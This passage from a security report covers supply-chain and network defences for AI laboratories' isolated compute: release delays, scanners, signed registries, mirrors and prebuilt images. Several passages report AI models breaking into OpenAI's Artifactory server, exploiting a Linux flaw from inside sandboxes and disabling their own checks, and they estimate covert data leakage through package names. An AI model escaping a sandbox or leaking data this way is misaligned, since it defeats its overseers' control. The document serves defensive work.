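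A mismatch between a published package and its rebuild is weak evidence of an attack. The most common cause was a different version of a build tool. For example, one Python package was built with version 3.2.3 of Cython, which turns Python code into C, and rebuilt with version 3.2.6. A laboratory that blocked every mismatch would reject about a third of the PyPI packages it managed to rebuild, nearly all of them presumably harmless.

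Packages with attestations matched more often, mainly because the projects that publish them have tidier build processes. When the researchers rebuilt the same packages with and without the recorded source information, using it raised the match rate by at most 3.6 percentage points. Provenance can also list the wrong source, because some release processes change the code after they start, while the record lists the version from before the change.

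AI software is especially hard to verify this way. Packages with compiled code matched far less often than pure Python ones, because compiled output depends on the compiler and its settings. vLLM's prebuilt files for different processors contain compiled code. A laboratory could build its few most sensitive packages from source itself. It would then not have to trust the publisher's build machines, but it would have to secure its own.

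### Proof of which registry supplied a package

With the Python checks described so far, a client cannot tell that `lab-metrics` should have come from the laboratory's server and not from PyPI, unless a lockfile already holds the right hash. In McCann's proposal, the publisher signs the package, and the registry checks that signature and adds its own when it accepts the package. The client's settings list which registry is responsible for which names and a fingerprint of each registry's key. An outsider's `lab-metrics` 99.0.0 would lack the right signature, so the client would refuse it.

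A signature stays inside the package, unlike a setting in pip or uv, so an investigator can check it months later. It would also survive a proxy that merges its sources. But the laboratory's server would have to sign only the packages that staff publish there. If it signed everything it relayed, an outsider's package would get a valid signature too.

McCann presents a proof that, under his assumptions, the chance of a successful dependency confusion attack is zero. This result depends largely on the assumptions, which rule out both a stolen registry key and a break-in at the private registry. Models broke into OpenAI's Artifactory server in 2026, and if such a server held the signing key, they might have been able to sign any package. Keeping the key on a separate machine would make the proposal considerably stronger.

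He criticises existing defences for depending on configuration, but his own defence also depends on someone listing the names and fingerprints correctly, and it has no way to cancel a stolen key. He has built the system for his own company's platform, where checking a package takes one or two milliseconds, so speed is not an obstacle.

The closest existing systems suggest that enforcing registry signatures may be a problem. NuGet, the package system for Microsoft's .NET, has supported them since 2019 but, according to McCann, doesn't check them during installation by default. McCann's comparison also lists npm as having no registry signature, although Santos-Grueiro found that npm signs every release with its own key. Most npm users apparently never run the command that checks this signature. A laboratory with a handful of internal packages can already get much of the same protection by configuring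 uv to fetch those packages only from the internal index.

### Three attacks, and why valid provenance is not enough

The checks differ most clearly when an attacker changes a file after publication, steals a publishing account, or takes over the build.

| Check | Changed file | Stolen publishing account | Compromised build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash supplied by the proxy | Fails if the attacker controls the proxy | Fails | Fails |
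| Hash recorded independently | Detects it | Keeps the old version until someone updates the lockfile | Same as for a stolen account |
| The Update Framework, with the registry signing | Detects it | Fails | Fails |
| Go's checksum database | Detects it | Fails | Fails |
| Attestation from the expected repository | Detects it | Detects a direct upload, if the client insists on an attestation | Fails |
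| McCann's registry signature | Detects it, unless the attacker has the keys | Works only if the thief lacks the publisher's signing key | Fails |
| Independent rebuild | Detects it, if the package can be rebuilt | Detects code missing from the public source | Detects code missing from the public source |

The attack on Ultralytics in December 2024 shows the difference between the last two columns within one project. The malicious versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 came through the project's own release process. The attacker later uploaded 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 directly, using a token that nobody had revoked. A client that required an attestation from the project would have refused 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, but not 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, because those came from the expected source.

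Santos-Grueiro found that attackers had published 119 malicious versions of 46 npm packages through the projects' own trusted publishers. pnpm's rule flagged none of them. As with TanStack, the provenance of such versions can be entirely accurate, because the attacker controls the genuine build process.

Rebuilding a package from its public source won't reveal harmful code that is already in that source, because the rebuilt copy will contain it too. A maintainer can also be deceived, as in the XZ Utils case, or can decide to publish something harmful.

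Once people know that a release is bad, investigators can use its provenance to identify which build run produced it and which source it started from, then look for other packages from the same process. A laboratory can search its proxy for those packages if it kept the attestations when it stored the files.

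## Waiting, screening and blocking install scripts

The malicious TanStack versions had valid provenance, so a laboratory also needs defences that work when a malicious release comes from a legitimate project. It can wait before using a new release, examine the file at the proxy, and stop the package from running code during installation.

### How long harmful releases stay online

A release delay, or cooldown, is a rule against installing a new version until it has been public for a set time. If the registry removes a harmful version before then, people who follow the rule never install it. If removal takes longer, the delay only shortens the exposure. With a 24-hour delay, a harmful version that stays online for 60 hours can be installed for 36 of them.

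A proxy's cache can keep listing a version after PyPI has removed it. Suppose the delay is 24 hours, PyPI removes a version 23 hours after its release, and Artifactory refreshed its index page just before the removal. The page may list the version until almost hour 25, nearly an hour after the delay ends.

William Woodruff, who co-wrote Python's attestation standard, argued for release delays in a November 2025 essay. *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports that Woodruff examined ten prominent attacks from 2024 and 2025 and expected a delay to reduce exposure by 80 to 90%. Eight of the ten had a window of opportunity of less than a week (Nesbitt, 2026, *package managers need to cool down*). Another of the ten, the XZ Utils backdoor, went undetected for about five weeks. With so few attacks, one different case would change the result by ten percentage points.

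Santos-Grueiro tested pnpm's rule on a larger sample of 41 malicious releases, which stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day delay would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day delay would have kept out 40. Three days would have worked as well as seven, because no release with a known removal time stayed online for more than 2.5 days.

Both samples contain only attacks that somebody caught, and Santos-Grueiro's also excludes attacks through a project's own build process. The fake BoltDB module went undetected for longer than any delay a laboratory could tolerate.

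Waiting is particularly useful where updates are automatic. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) cites research showing that most dependency ranges accept new compatible releases without anyone's approval. In March 2026, Dependabot, GitHub's update program, switched a public project to the malicious axios version five minutes after that version was uploaded. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* reports that at least 895 public repositories upgraded to a malicious version. Dependabot now waits three days by default.

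### Settings in uv, pip, npm and pnpm

All four dependency managers can exclude releases younger than a set age, so the cutoff date moves forward each day. The settings and versions below come from Nesbitt, the April date for pip's change from Willison (2026), and the pnpm default from Santos-Grueiro.

| Tool | Setting | First version with a rolling delay | Delay if nobody sets one |
|---|---|---|---|
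| uv | `exclude-newer` | 0.9.17, December 2025 | None |
| pip | `--uploaded-prior-to` | 26.1, April 2026 | None |
| npm | `min-release-age` | 11.10.0, February 2026 | None |
| pnpm | `minimumReleaseAge` | 10.16, September 2025 | One day, since version 11 |

pnpm's default has a gap. If no matching version is old enough, it installs a newer one anyway. A package that an attacker registered this morning under a name invented by a language model has only new versions, so the default lets it through. Setting the delay explicitly makes it strict in versions since 11.1.3, which also check the age of releases already in the lockfile.

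In all four cases the client enforces the delay, using the upload times on the index page. A proxy that omits those times breaks the check. In *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (2026), the security company Semgrep describes introducing a one-week delay in its own projects. It says that packages from a registry without upload times need an exemption in uv. Semgrep exempted its whole private registry so that staff could use internal packages immediately, but it warns against doing this if the registry also mirrors public packages. On isolated compute, one proxy often supplies every package, so exempting it would remove the delay for all of them.

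Semgrep lets developers manage their own exceptions to the delay, which is reasonable for a company protecting its staff from accidents. This arrangement is less suitable for machines that run model-written code, because a program that can edit its own settings can turn off the delay.

A proxy can enforce a waiting period for every machine that depends on it. Package Proxy, an open-source tool from the security company Thinkst, by default returns a "not found" error for packages less than ten days old. It also logs every attempted installation (tl;dr sec newsletter, *Thinkst's Package Proxy, OpenAI Daybreak, AI Agents & Canaries*). gem.coop, a community server for Ruby packages, offers a similar service with a 48-hour delay.

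Wherever the check happens, it has to use the release date. PyPI records when it received a file, but software fetched from a code repository has at least two possible dates, including when the version was prepared and when it was released. Nesbitt found that Dependabot uses the earlier of these for GitHub's build components, so a version prepared 100 days ago and released yesterday passes a seven-day delay.

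### What happens if everybody waits

Waiting to install a new release protects users partly because other people install it first. Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, calls those people "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers" and doubts that a whole community could rely on waiting. If everyone waited a week, people might just discover attacks a week later.

Woodruff replies that security companies scan new releases whether or not anyone installs them, and have a financial reason to find malware quickly. He also expects some people to keep installing releases immediately. In carlana's forum thread *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, he cites the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks as examples that scanning parties discovered.

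LiteLLM is a poor example, because the malware had already crashed a computer when it was discovered in March. The Tensorlake attack, which researchers detected in about 11 minutes, supports him better. Scanners don't need victims to work, but victims' reports have sometimes mattered, and neither side has measured how much slower detection would be without those reports.

Attackers can also adapt to a delay. ReversingLabs, another security company, quotes Vishal Agarwal's warning that patient attackers will postpone the harmful behaviour until the delay has passed. A seven-day delay helps against malware that stays inactive for ten days only if somebody recognises the code before it runs.

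Paterson prefers an upload queue, in which the registry holds each release for some days before distributing it. Meanwhile, the registry could scan the file and notify the project's maintainers, who might spot a release they had not made. A queue would protect people who never change their settings. But it would depend on scanners and volunteer testers even more than a delay does, since ordinary users could not install the release while it waited. PyPI had not announced plans for a queue when Brockmeier wrote in April 2026.

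### Urgent fixes

A delay also holds back security fixes. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found that most flaws in npm packages become public at about the time their fix appears. A seven-day delay can therefore leave a machine running software with a publicly known flaw for a week.

Tools that delay new releases usually make an exception for fixes. Dependabot sends security updates immediately, and Package Proxy has a bypass for critical ones. Hex, the dependency manager for the Elixir language, lifts the delay if the installed version has been withdrawn or has a published security advisory. Cargo's experimental version has the user request one exact release and records that choice in the lockfile, so no permanent exemption remains.

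Exceptions based on advisories fail when nobody labels the release as a fix. *Original Sin of npm* notes that maintainers often repair security flaws without saying so. A reader of Brockmeier's article pointed out that an attacker could also present malware as an urgent fix, because anyone can get a CVE number issued. Another reader replied that an attacker might not want the attention, which is plausible but not a reliable safeguard.

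An exception should cover one version. Santos-Grueiro found 290 public repositories that had exempted whole packages from pnpm's separate check for weaker evidence of origin. Exempting all of axios to admit the genuine version 0.30.3 would also have admitted the attacker's 0.30.4. Exempting a whole package from a delay would be the same mistake.

For most libraries, waiting a few days for a fix is less risky on isolated machines than on a public website, because outsiders cannot reach the unpatched flaw. Models running inside can still reach it, as OpenAI's agents did with a published Linux flaw in July 2026, so fixes for the operating system, the sandbox and the proxy itself should skip the delay.

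### Approval lists and malware scanners

The strictest form of screening is to block every package until somebody approves it. Thinkst does this internally for npm packages, and its developers have to request additions. The approval should name an exact version and hash, because a laboratory that approved LiteLLM by name alone would have accepted its malicious releases too.

Approval lists are easiest to maintain for training software that changes on a schedule. They work less well for model-written code, whose dependencies are hard to predict. If staff approve new requests without examining them, the list adds delay but little protection.

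Scanners can examine far more packages than people can. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 scanners on 6,420 malicious package versions and 7,288 popular packages presumed harmless. The table shows five results, with false-alarm rates calculated from the published counts and precision figures.

| Scanner | How it works | Malicious versions caught | Harmless packages flagged |
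|---|---|---|---|
| IntelGuard | A language model compares the code with known malware | 93.8% | 1.5% |
| GuardDog | Rules trace data from sensitive places to the network | 89.9% | 2.5% |
| GENIE | Strict rules for data theft | 46.1% | 0.1% |
| SocketAI | A language model judges the code alone | 44.4% | 0.7% |
| Packj, without running the code | Flags any use of sensitive functions | 98.7% | 85.5% |

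Malicious and harmless programs often use the same functions. For example, build tools and backdoors both start other programs. Packj catches nearly all malware because it flags nearly every package. The two language-model scanners used the same model, so the large difference in their results came from how the task was set up. SocketAI's designers instructed the model to challenge its own reasons for flagging a package, which often led it to dismiss real malware.

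Even a low false-alarm rate creates work when attacks are rare. Suppose a proxy screens 10,000 new releases and ten are harmful. GuardDog would catch about nine of them, but it would also flag about 246 harmless releases. Staff would have to review about 255 releases to find nine attacks, and might start approving flagged releases without checking them.

The benchmark may also overstate GuardDog's performance, because the experts who labelled the malware used it and another scanner to locate suspicious code. In addition, 80.3% of the malicious versions did not conceal the harmful code. GuardDog caught only 7% of the malicious versions that generated and executed new code at runtime. A machine-learning scanner's score fell from 87% to 39% between 2021 and 2023 as attackers adopted shorter code that looked more like ordinary packages.

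These figures all come from npm, but much AI software comes from PyPI. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) tested a new Python scanner, PyGuard, on live uploads for three months. Among 8,249 new packages, PyGuard found 219 malicious ones that two major databases had not listed, and PyPI confirmed all of them. Older scanners produced more than 7,342 false alarms over the same period. PyGuard's developers ran the test themselves, and the test cannot measure how many malicious packages the scanner missed.

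A quarantining proxy holds each file until its scan finishes, then keeps flagged files back for a person to review. It should also recheck stored files as new reports appear, because *Gordian Knot* found more than 4,500 malicious packages still on major PyPI mirrors.

*Your upstream is not your friend*, by the proxy vendor Cloudsmith, argues that packages hijacked by the Shai-Hulud worm would have passed a scan at first download. This is true if the scan covers only the earlier, clean version. A proxy that scans each release separately might catch the hijacked one, but not by checking a list of known malware, which will not yet include it.

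### Testing a package the way the job uses it

Some harmful code gives no sign of itself until a program calls a particular function. Preflight, the system that Jandali and colleagues described in November 2026, therefore tests a package by using it in the same way as the application that needs it:

1. Preflight reads the application's code and lists the functions it uses from each package. It rejects dependencies without a fixed version.
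2. A language model writes a short test program that calls those functions. Fixed rules check the program and can send it back for revision.
3. Preflight installs the package and runs the test in a restricted container. It records network connections, access to secrets, changed files and any other programs the package starts.
4. Where a suitable earlier version exists, Preflight repeats the test with it and looks for new behaviour.
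5. If the verdict is clean, a signed certificate allows that application to run with those exact dependencies.

Fixed rules also decide the verdict, which is "malicious" if there are two critical findings and "suspicious" if there is one. The researchers had hoped to use a language model here as well, but in every incident test the recorded evidence was too long for the model.

Preflight returned a malicious verdict for Ultralytics, ctx (another Python package), Microsoft's DurableTask, and LiteLLM when used as a gateway. It returned a clean verdict for LiteLLM when used only to call a model, so anyone who later used the same installation as a gateway would need to test it again. As with Ultralytics, importing ctx alone did not reveal the attack.

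The DurableTask result is weaker than it looks because the verdict rested on three network addresses, two of which belonged to the test environment. Without those two, Preflight's rule would have rated it "suspicious". The researchers also had no clean earlier version to compare it with.

None of the 100 harmless packages triggered an alarm, but with a sample of that size, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. Four known attacks are also too few to estimate the detection rate reliably. The method is promising because it observes what a package does for a specific job, and writing all nine test programs cost only about three cents. But it can miss behaviour that depends on unusual input or on the machine, and the restricted container may prevent later stages of an attack from running.

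Preflight needs the application's code as well as the package, so it fits better in the laboratory's build process than on the proxy.

### Blocking install scripts

npm packages can have three kinds of install script: `preinstall`, `install` and `postinstall`. Guo and colleagues found at least one such script in 81.6% of their malicious versions, and they cite earlier research that found them in only 2.2% of npm packages overall. Turning these scripts off therefore blocks a common route for malware while affecting few legitimate packages. An administrator has to block all three kinds, since Cloudsmith reports that the second Shai-Hulud wave moved its code from `postinstall` to an earlier stage.

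Some legitimate packages use install scripts to compile code for the user's machine or download a ready-built program. If the script is blocked, the installation may appear to succeed and the application may fail later. If the 2.2% figure held for a project with 500 dependencies, about 11 of them would have scripts. Staff could test those packages and run only the necessary scripts, on a build machine that holds no valuable secrets. Scripts that download files from other websites would fail on isolated compute unless the firewall allowed the connection.

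The nearest equivalent for Python is to accept only wheels. This blocks packages published only as source code. Staff can build wheels for those packages on a separate machine and upload them to the internal repository.

Neither measure stops code that runs after installation, as in four of the six 2026 attacks compared earlier. Install scripts are also common in npm malware partly because they have usually worked. If more laboratories block them, attackers can move the same code into a file that the application loads.

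### From upload to installation

Suppose a new version of one of vLLM's dependencies appears on PyPI at noon on Monday, and the laboratory has a three-day delay. The three controls apply in this order:

1. **Waiting.** Until noon on Thursday, the proxy leaves the version off its index page. Outside researchers and security companies have that time to examine it.
2. **Screening.** The proxy gets a fresh index page from PyPI. If the version is still there, the proxy downloads the complete file, checks it against current malware reports and scans it. A flagged file stays in quarantine until someone has reviewed it. Otherwise, the proxy lists the version, and an engineer can add it to the lockfile and test it with the real application in a sandbox.
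3. **Installation.** The build machine installs the version with install scripts disabled, or from a wheel. The harmful code could still run when a job imports the package, so the firewall and the limits on the job's credentials still matter.

Scanning after the wait lets the proxy use anything that others discovered in those three days. But a harmful release that survives the delay has often already passed other people's scanners, so the laboratory's scanner will probably catch a smaller share of these releases than it did in Guo's benchmark. Multiplying the rates at which harmful releases get past each check would therefore probably underestimate how many get past both.

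An urgent fix should skip only the waiting. Screening then matters more than usual, because outsiders have had little time to examine the release.

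## Network designs for compute that needs packages

Waiting and screening help a laboratory decide which packages to admit. It must also choose how to connect isolated machines to those packages, because a program on such a machine can try to use the connection for something else. The options range from letting machines contact public registries to giving them no package service.

### Counting a machine's real reach

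An allowlist names the destinations a machine may contact, but a program on the machine that takes over one of those destinations can also use that service's connections. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) bases sandbox design on the rule that a machine's reach includes the reach of every service it can take over.

An operator can work out that reach by starting with a list of the services on the allowlist. For each one that a program could take over, the operator adds everything that service can contact, then repeats this for the additions until the list stops growing.

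A sandbox's allowlist might have only two entries, a package proxy and a logging service. If the proxy can contact any website, a program that takes it over can reach the entire web. If a firewall limits the proxy to PyPI's two servers, and the logging service can contact only one storage server, the sandbox can reach five destinations directly or indirectly: the proxy, the logging service, the storage server and the two PyPI servers.

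Credentials stored on a service also extend the list, because they open other services.

It is hard to judge which services a program could take over. It is safest to assume all of them, since OpenAI's testing agents later found flaws in almost every supporting service they attacked. The risk also grows with the number of services a sandbox can reach. If it can reach five, and each independently has a 10% chance of an exploitable flaw, there is a 41% chance that at least one is exploitable.

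Placing two barriers in series makes a breach less likely. An attacker with a 10% chance of defeating each barrier has a 1% chance of defeating both, if the two chances are independent. Two copies of the same proxy software would probably share the same flaw, so a simple firewall behind the proxy is a better second barrier than another copy of the proxy.

### Five designs

| Design | What may enter | What may leave | If an attacker takes over the package service |
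|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access to allowlisted registries | Anything on those registries | Package names, and uploads unless a filter blocks them | Every user of that public registry is at risk |
| One shared proxy that fetches on request | Anything on its upstream registries | Package names and versions | The attacker gains all the proxy's connections and can attack every job that uses it |
| A separate proxy for each trust level, with restricted outbound access | What the rules for that level allow | Package names and versions, to approved registries only | The attacker gains the approved registries and can attack jobs at the same level |
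| A mirror filled in advance through one-way import | What staff have selected | Nothing through the import link | The attacker can attack other jobs that use the mirror |
| Prebuilt images with no package service | What the build put into the image | Nothing through a package service | There is no such service to attack while the job runs |

Direct access can be limited to specific programs. NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox lets me restrict an AI coding agent* (2026) describes OpenShell, a sandbox whose settings can allow pip and uv to contact PyPI and block every other program from doing so. An agent can still leak information through the package names it gives to pip.

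With a narrow allowlist, direct access may be safer than a shared proxy. A program that takes over a proxy with unrestricted internet access can reach the whole internet, whereas a program that can contact only PyPI gains little from attacking it, because PyPI is hard to take over. But direct access needs some control over uploads. npm, for example, receives new packages at the same address that serves downloads, so a firewall that sees only the destination of an encrypted connection cannot distinguish uploads from downloads. Blocking uploads requires a filter that decrypts the traffic, and that filter must also be protected.

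Each proxy should run on its own server, with its own database and tokens. Separate repositories on one Artifactory server would not be enough, because several of the flaws that JFrog disclosed in 2026 could have let an ordinary user become an administrator of the whole server.

A mirror can receive its files over a link whose hardware carries data in only one direction. The receiving side cannot request a damaged file again, so the sender has to supply hashes and repeat the transfer when necessary. The mirror can be a plain web server with a read-only disk, because pip needs only project pages and package files. Such a server has no administration page and never opens the packages, so it gives an attacker much less to exploit than Artifactory or Nexus does.

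Sonatype's *An Air Gap Doesn't Remove the Supply Chain* points out that an air gap controls the path software takes but not what the software contains.

With prebuilt images, the host computer fetches the complete software environment before the job starts, so the job never needs to contact a package service. The machine that builds the image still does, and a harmful package in the image reaches every job that uses that image.

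### Storage, delay and staff time

The estimates below assume weekly imports for the mirror and weekly builds for the images.

| Design | Storage | Wait for a new package | Main work for staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access | None | None | Maintaining the allowlist |
| One shared proxy | Whatever jobs have requested | Up to two hours with Artifactory's defaults | Patching one server |
| Separate proxies | The same packages, stored several times | The same | Patching every server and maintaining its firewall rules |
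| Mirror | About 1 TB for a selection, 44 to 100 TB for all of PyPI | Up to a week | Selecting, screening and importing packages |
| Prebuilt images | About 1 TB a year for a weekly image of 20 GB | Up to a week | Building and testing images |

On 1 August 2026, PyPI gave the total size of its release files as 43.6 TB. Two weeks later, PyPI (2026) wrote that it keeps about 100 TB of package archives in Amazon's storage service. It does not explain the difference, so it is safer to plan for the larger figure when building a complete mirror. Copying 43.6 TB over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about four days.

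An AI laboratory can easily afford that much disk space, but screening a complete mirror would take a lot of staff time. piwheels' *PyPI stats 2026* (2026) counted 736,344 packages with 8,234,245 versions in March 2026, up from 2,766,603 versions in 2021, which is a net increase of about 3,000 versions a day. If a scanner wrongly flagged 2.5% of the new versions, as GuardDog did with npm packages, staff would have about 75 false alarms to review each day. At ten minutes each, that would take 12.5 hours.

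A mirror of selected packages takes far less space. All releases of torch, ray, scipy, numpy, vLLM and one of NVIDIA's main libraries total 634 GB, or about 1.5% of PyPI. The mirror is even smaller if it holds only the versions in the laboratory's lockfiles. For example, all of vLLM's releases take up 36.7 GB, but the three files of version 0.29.0 take up less than 1 GB.

The registry bears much of the cost of direct access. PyPI delivers about 10 petabytes of packages a day and asks its users to cache what they install. A laboratory that started 10,000 sandboxes a day and downloaded 1 GB for each would account for about a thousandth of that traffic. PyPI is considering rate limits for its heaviest users, which could slow jobs at a laboratory that relies on direct access.

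Running separate proxies multiplies the patching work. JFrog released six versions in Artifactory's 7.161 line between 5 September and 2 November 2026, and at least three of them concerned security. A laboratory with three Artifactory servers would have needed 18 upgrades in 58 days to keep them current. Automation can do most of this, but someone still has to check that each upgrade works.

### Hardening a package proxy

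A job that installs packages only needs to download them. GitLab recommends blocking every other proxy function, including administration, configuration and token renewal. The block belongs in a small gateway in front of the proxy, where it still works if the proxy's own permission checks fail. If jobs use short-lived tokens, the scheduler can renew them through a separate connection that the jobs cannot reach.

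The gateway should also refuse uploads from installation jobs, in case a flaw in the proxy lets them upload despite their read-only tokens. The proxy should refuse anonymous users so that each request in its log can be traced to a job. Requiring a login helps investigators more than it stops attackers, because some of Artifactory's flaws could be exploited without one.

GitLab also advises limiting the proxy's outgoing connections to the registries it serves. A separate firewall has to enforce this limit, because an attacker with administrator rights on the proxy can change the proxy's own settings. The firewall should also block internal addresses, including the address of the cloud metadata service.

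Administrators who patch quickly sometimes have to install a fix without knowing what it fixes. JFrog says its release of 26 October 2026 for the 7.161 line resolved several high-severity flaws, but it withheld the details to give customers time to upgrade. Waiting for those details would have left a server exposed. On 5 September, JFrog also disabled remote installation of plugins, or add-on programs, by default. Plugins already on a server keep working after the upgrade, so an administrator still has to check for any that should not be there.

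A package proxy should be easier to monitor than most servers because its normal traffic is repetitive. GitLab suggests alerts for connections that stay open, large outgoing transfers, repeated requests for missing packages and any call to an administrative function.

Two of GitLab's assumptions need adjusting for AI work. GitLab expects downloads to be small, but AI libraries such as PyTorch are large. It also treats a run of requests for missing packages as suspicious, but language models regularly generate requests for packages that do not exist. If 4% of requests for model-chosen packages failed for this reason, 10,000 requests would produce about 400 misses on an ordinary day. An alert should therefore compare each job with similar jobs.

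Finally, GitLab recommends treating any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it faced the public internet. For a package proxy, this means that a flaw exploitable with an ordinary account is as urgent to fix as one exploitable without an account.

### Package access in AI companies' coding sandboxes

AI companies document package access mainly for the sandboxes where their products write and run code for customers. These documents are evidence of what the companies consider a reasonable compromise, but they do not describe training clusters.

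Anthropic offers three levels of network access for cloud sessions of Claude Code: None, Limited and Full. New environments start at Limited, with package managers allowed. The default allowlist has more than 100 entries and goes well beyond package registries. It includes `*.amazonaws.com` and `*.googleapis.com`, which cover storage that anyone can rent, so a program could try to send data to an outsider's account there. All internet traffic goes through a security proxy, which may catch some of these attempts.

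At the level called None, a session can still reach GitHub, outside tools that the user has connected, and services for which the user has stored a key, because that traffic takes other routes. Anthropic keeps the stored keys outside the virtual machine and adds them to requests that have left it. It never adds them to requests to PyPI, npm and several other public registries, so a program in the session cannot publish a package there with a stored key.

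In a separate sandbox for data analysis, Anthropic lets users turn off any group of built-in destinations except package management.

OpenAI chose the opposite default for Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a "two-phase runtime model", in which a setup script installs packages with network access and the agent then works offline. Users can also give the agent network access. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a ready-made list of 71 domains for common dependencies and an option to allow only requests that read data. That option blocks ordinary uploads, but the agent can still send information out in the address of a read request.

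Codex's setup script has full internet access, so a harmful install script that runs during setup can contact its server, even though the agent is offline afterwards.

Both companies save the prepared environment to avoid repeating the installation. Anthropic reuses a snapshot for about seven days, and OpenAI's *Cloud environments* says that business customers share a saved environment among everyone with access to it. A malicious release can last much longer in a snapshot than on PyPI. If a setup script had installed LiteLLM in Anthropic's environment during the two and a half hours of the March attack, new sessions could have started with the malware for about a week. Changing the setup script forces a rebuild.

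Other companies offer similar choices. *Internet Access*, from the documentation for Amazon's coding tool Kiro, recommends the strictest of three access levels for tasks that need no outside packages. GitHub's *Network Permissions* explains that users can allow access one programming language at a time, so a Python project can run without access to npm.

In May, OpenAI (2026) described stricter settings for its own staff's use of Codex. The company allows expected destinations, blocks others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The sample settings automatically approve only two destinations, neither of which is a package registry. An automated reviewer can grant some approvals, so a request may go ahead without a person reading it.

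### What RAND and later work ask for

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, proposes five security levels. Each level describes the attackers a laboratory should be able to stop and the measures it would probably need to do so.

| Level | Attackers | Software suppliers | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Check a program's reputation before using it | Keep sensitive data inside the organisation |
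| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Review suppliers' security | Keep weights on servers only |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Keep an inventory of software and use very little outside code near the weights | Use dedicated machines for weights |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state groups | Run only approved programs and require SLSA Level 3 for all software | Isolate weight storage and limit its output rate in hardware |
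| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Use only internal software or extremely reliable suppliers | Store weights on a completely isolated network |

SL4 would already rule out ordinary use of public registries, because about half of the popular npm packages that Santos-Grueiro examined lack even signed provenance. A laboratory would have to build much of its software itself.

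RAND interviewed more than 30 experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 was enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The most disputed measures were those expected to reduce productivity the most, including several of the strict forms of isolation. RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet achievable in 2024.

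The levels cover only the theft of weights, and limiting the output rate does little to protect smaller secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that a few lines of code can convey an important research idea. If each package name carries 19 bits, a program could send 2,000 characters of code through a proxy in roughly 840 requests. RAND's third level of protection for research ideas adds network segmentation and supply chain assurance.

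*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns the highest level into a draft standard, written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group separate from RAND. It requires every system that handles the most sensitive models' weights to be on an air-gapped network containing especially protected areas called weight enclaves. Material from outside, including code, first goes to a physically separate staging area. Automated systems screen it there, and people review at least a sample of what those systems flag.

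According to the draft, current screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. The draft leaves measures aimed specifically at misaligned models to later versions, although many of its controls would restrict these models too.

Other standards are at an early stage. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency, analyses threats and gives basic recommendations. The agenda for a July workshop at NIST (2026) lists a talk on a RAND standard for SL3.

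### A design for a trusted training job

Take a training job that will run for three weeks on 1,000 machines with access to a model's weights. Staff have reviewed its code, and a lockfile lists every package. Since the dependencies are known, live package access would add risk for little benefit. The best choice is a prebuilt image, with a mirror to supply the machine that builds it:

1. Staff bring the listed packages into a staging area, wait out the release delay and screen the files.
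2. They import the approved files into the mirror.
3. A build machine without access to the weights installs the packages from the mirror, checks their hashes and creates the image.
4. Staff test the image with a short training run on a few machines and then sign it.
5. The training machines accept only signed images and have no connection to the mirror.

Thiergart and colleagues require code to be tested and signed before it enters a weight enclave. They also prohibit interactive coding there, so an engineer cannot install a missing library during a run.

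If a package is missing from the image, engineers have to build, test and sign a new image. If that takes two hours and all 1,000 machines stand idle, the laboratory loses 2,000 machine-hours. The short test run should prevent most such delays. Engineers can also use the mirror freely on development machines that hold no weights, and build the image after the list of packages has settled.

A harmful package that passed the screening would still run on all 1,000 machines, next to the weights. It would have no package token to steal and no proxy to attack. The firewall and the limits on outgoing data would provide the remaining protection.

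### The dispute over model-written code

For a service that runs thousands of short programs written by models and has no access to weights, the main argument for a live proxy is that nobody can list all the packages these programs will need.

Even a good mirror can cause many failures. If a task needs five packages and the mirror has 99% of the packages that models request, about 5% of tasks will lack at least one. To reduce that to 1%, the mirror must have 99.8%. These failures distort test results and could also teach a model in training to avoid useful libraries.

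In the forum thread *Codex cloud agent unable to install pnpm dependencies*, several users complained that JavaScript projects failed because the sandbox had no internet connection after setup. OpenAI then let users configure network access. The complaints are anecdotal, and some of the failures may have had other causes, but the thread shows that customers notice when packages are missing.

The argument against live access is that it creates security risks. OpenAI warns that it can lead to stolen code or secrets, malware, and prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions contained in outside text. A package's README can contain such instructions. Model-written code can also attack a live proxy, which is a complicated program with an internet connection. OpenAI removed Artifactory from its research containers after models attacked it.

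Thiergart and colleagues would let models run experiments that no person has fully reviewed, but only in confined environments outside the weight enclaves. Those environments are still inside the air-gapped network, so they could use a mirror but not a live proxy.

Willison, an independent developer, called OpenAI's arrangement sensible when the company introduced it in 2025, because internet access is off by default and users who turn it on can restrict it to an allowlist. The compromise is reasonable for customers' existing projects, where the setup script can usually install the packages they need. It works less well when a model starts a project from scratch and chooses its libraries partway through the task.

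The right design depends on what the models are doing. For ordinary coding tasks, a separate proxy with restricted outbound access seems acceptable, provided that the sandbox holds no valuable secrets and no training job uses the same proxy. The case against live access is stronger for hacking tests and for training runs with models that are good at finding security flaws, because a breakout could harm people who never agreed to the risk, which is worse than a result spoiled by a missing package.

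For those runs, the laboratory should combine an image of common packages with a simple read-only mirror for the rest. The mirror must be a separate copy from the one that supplies training jobs, so that a program that takes it over cannot plant files for those jobs to download. Evaluators usually know their tasks in advance, so they can find many of the missing packages by working through the tasks before the models start.

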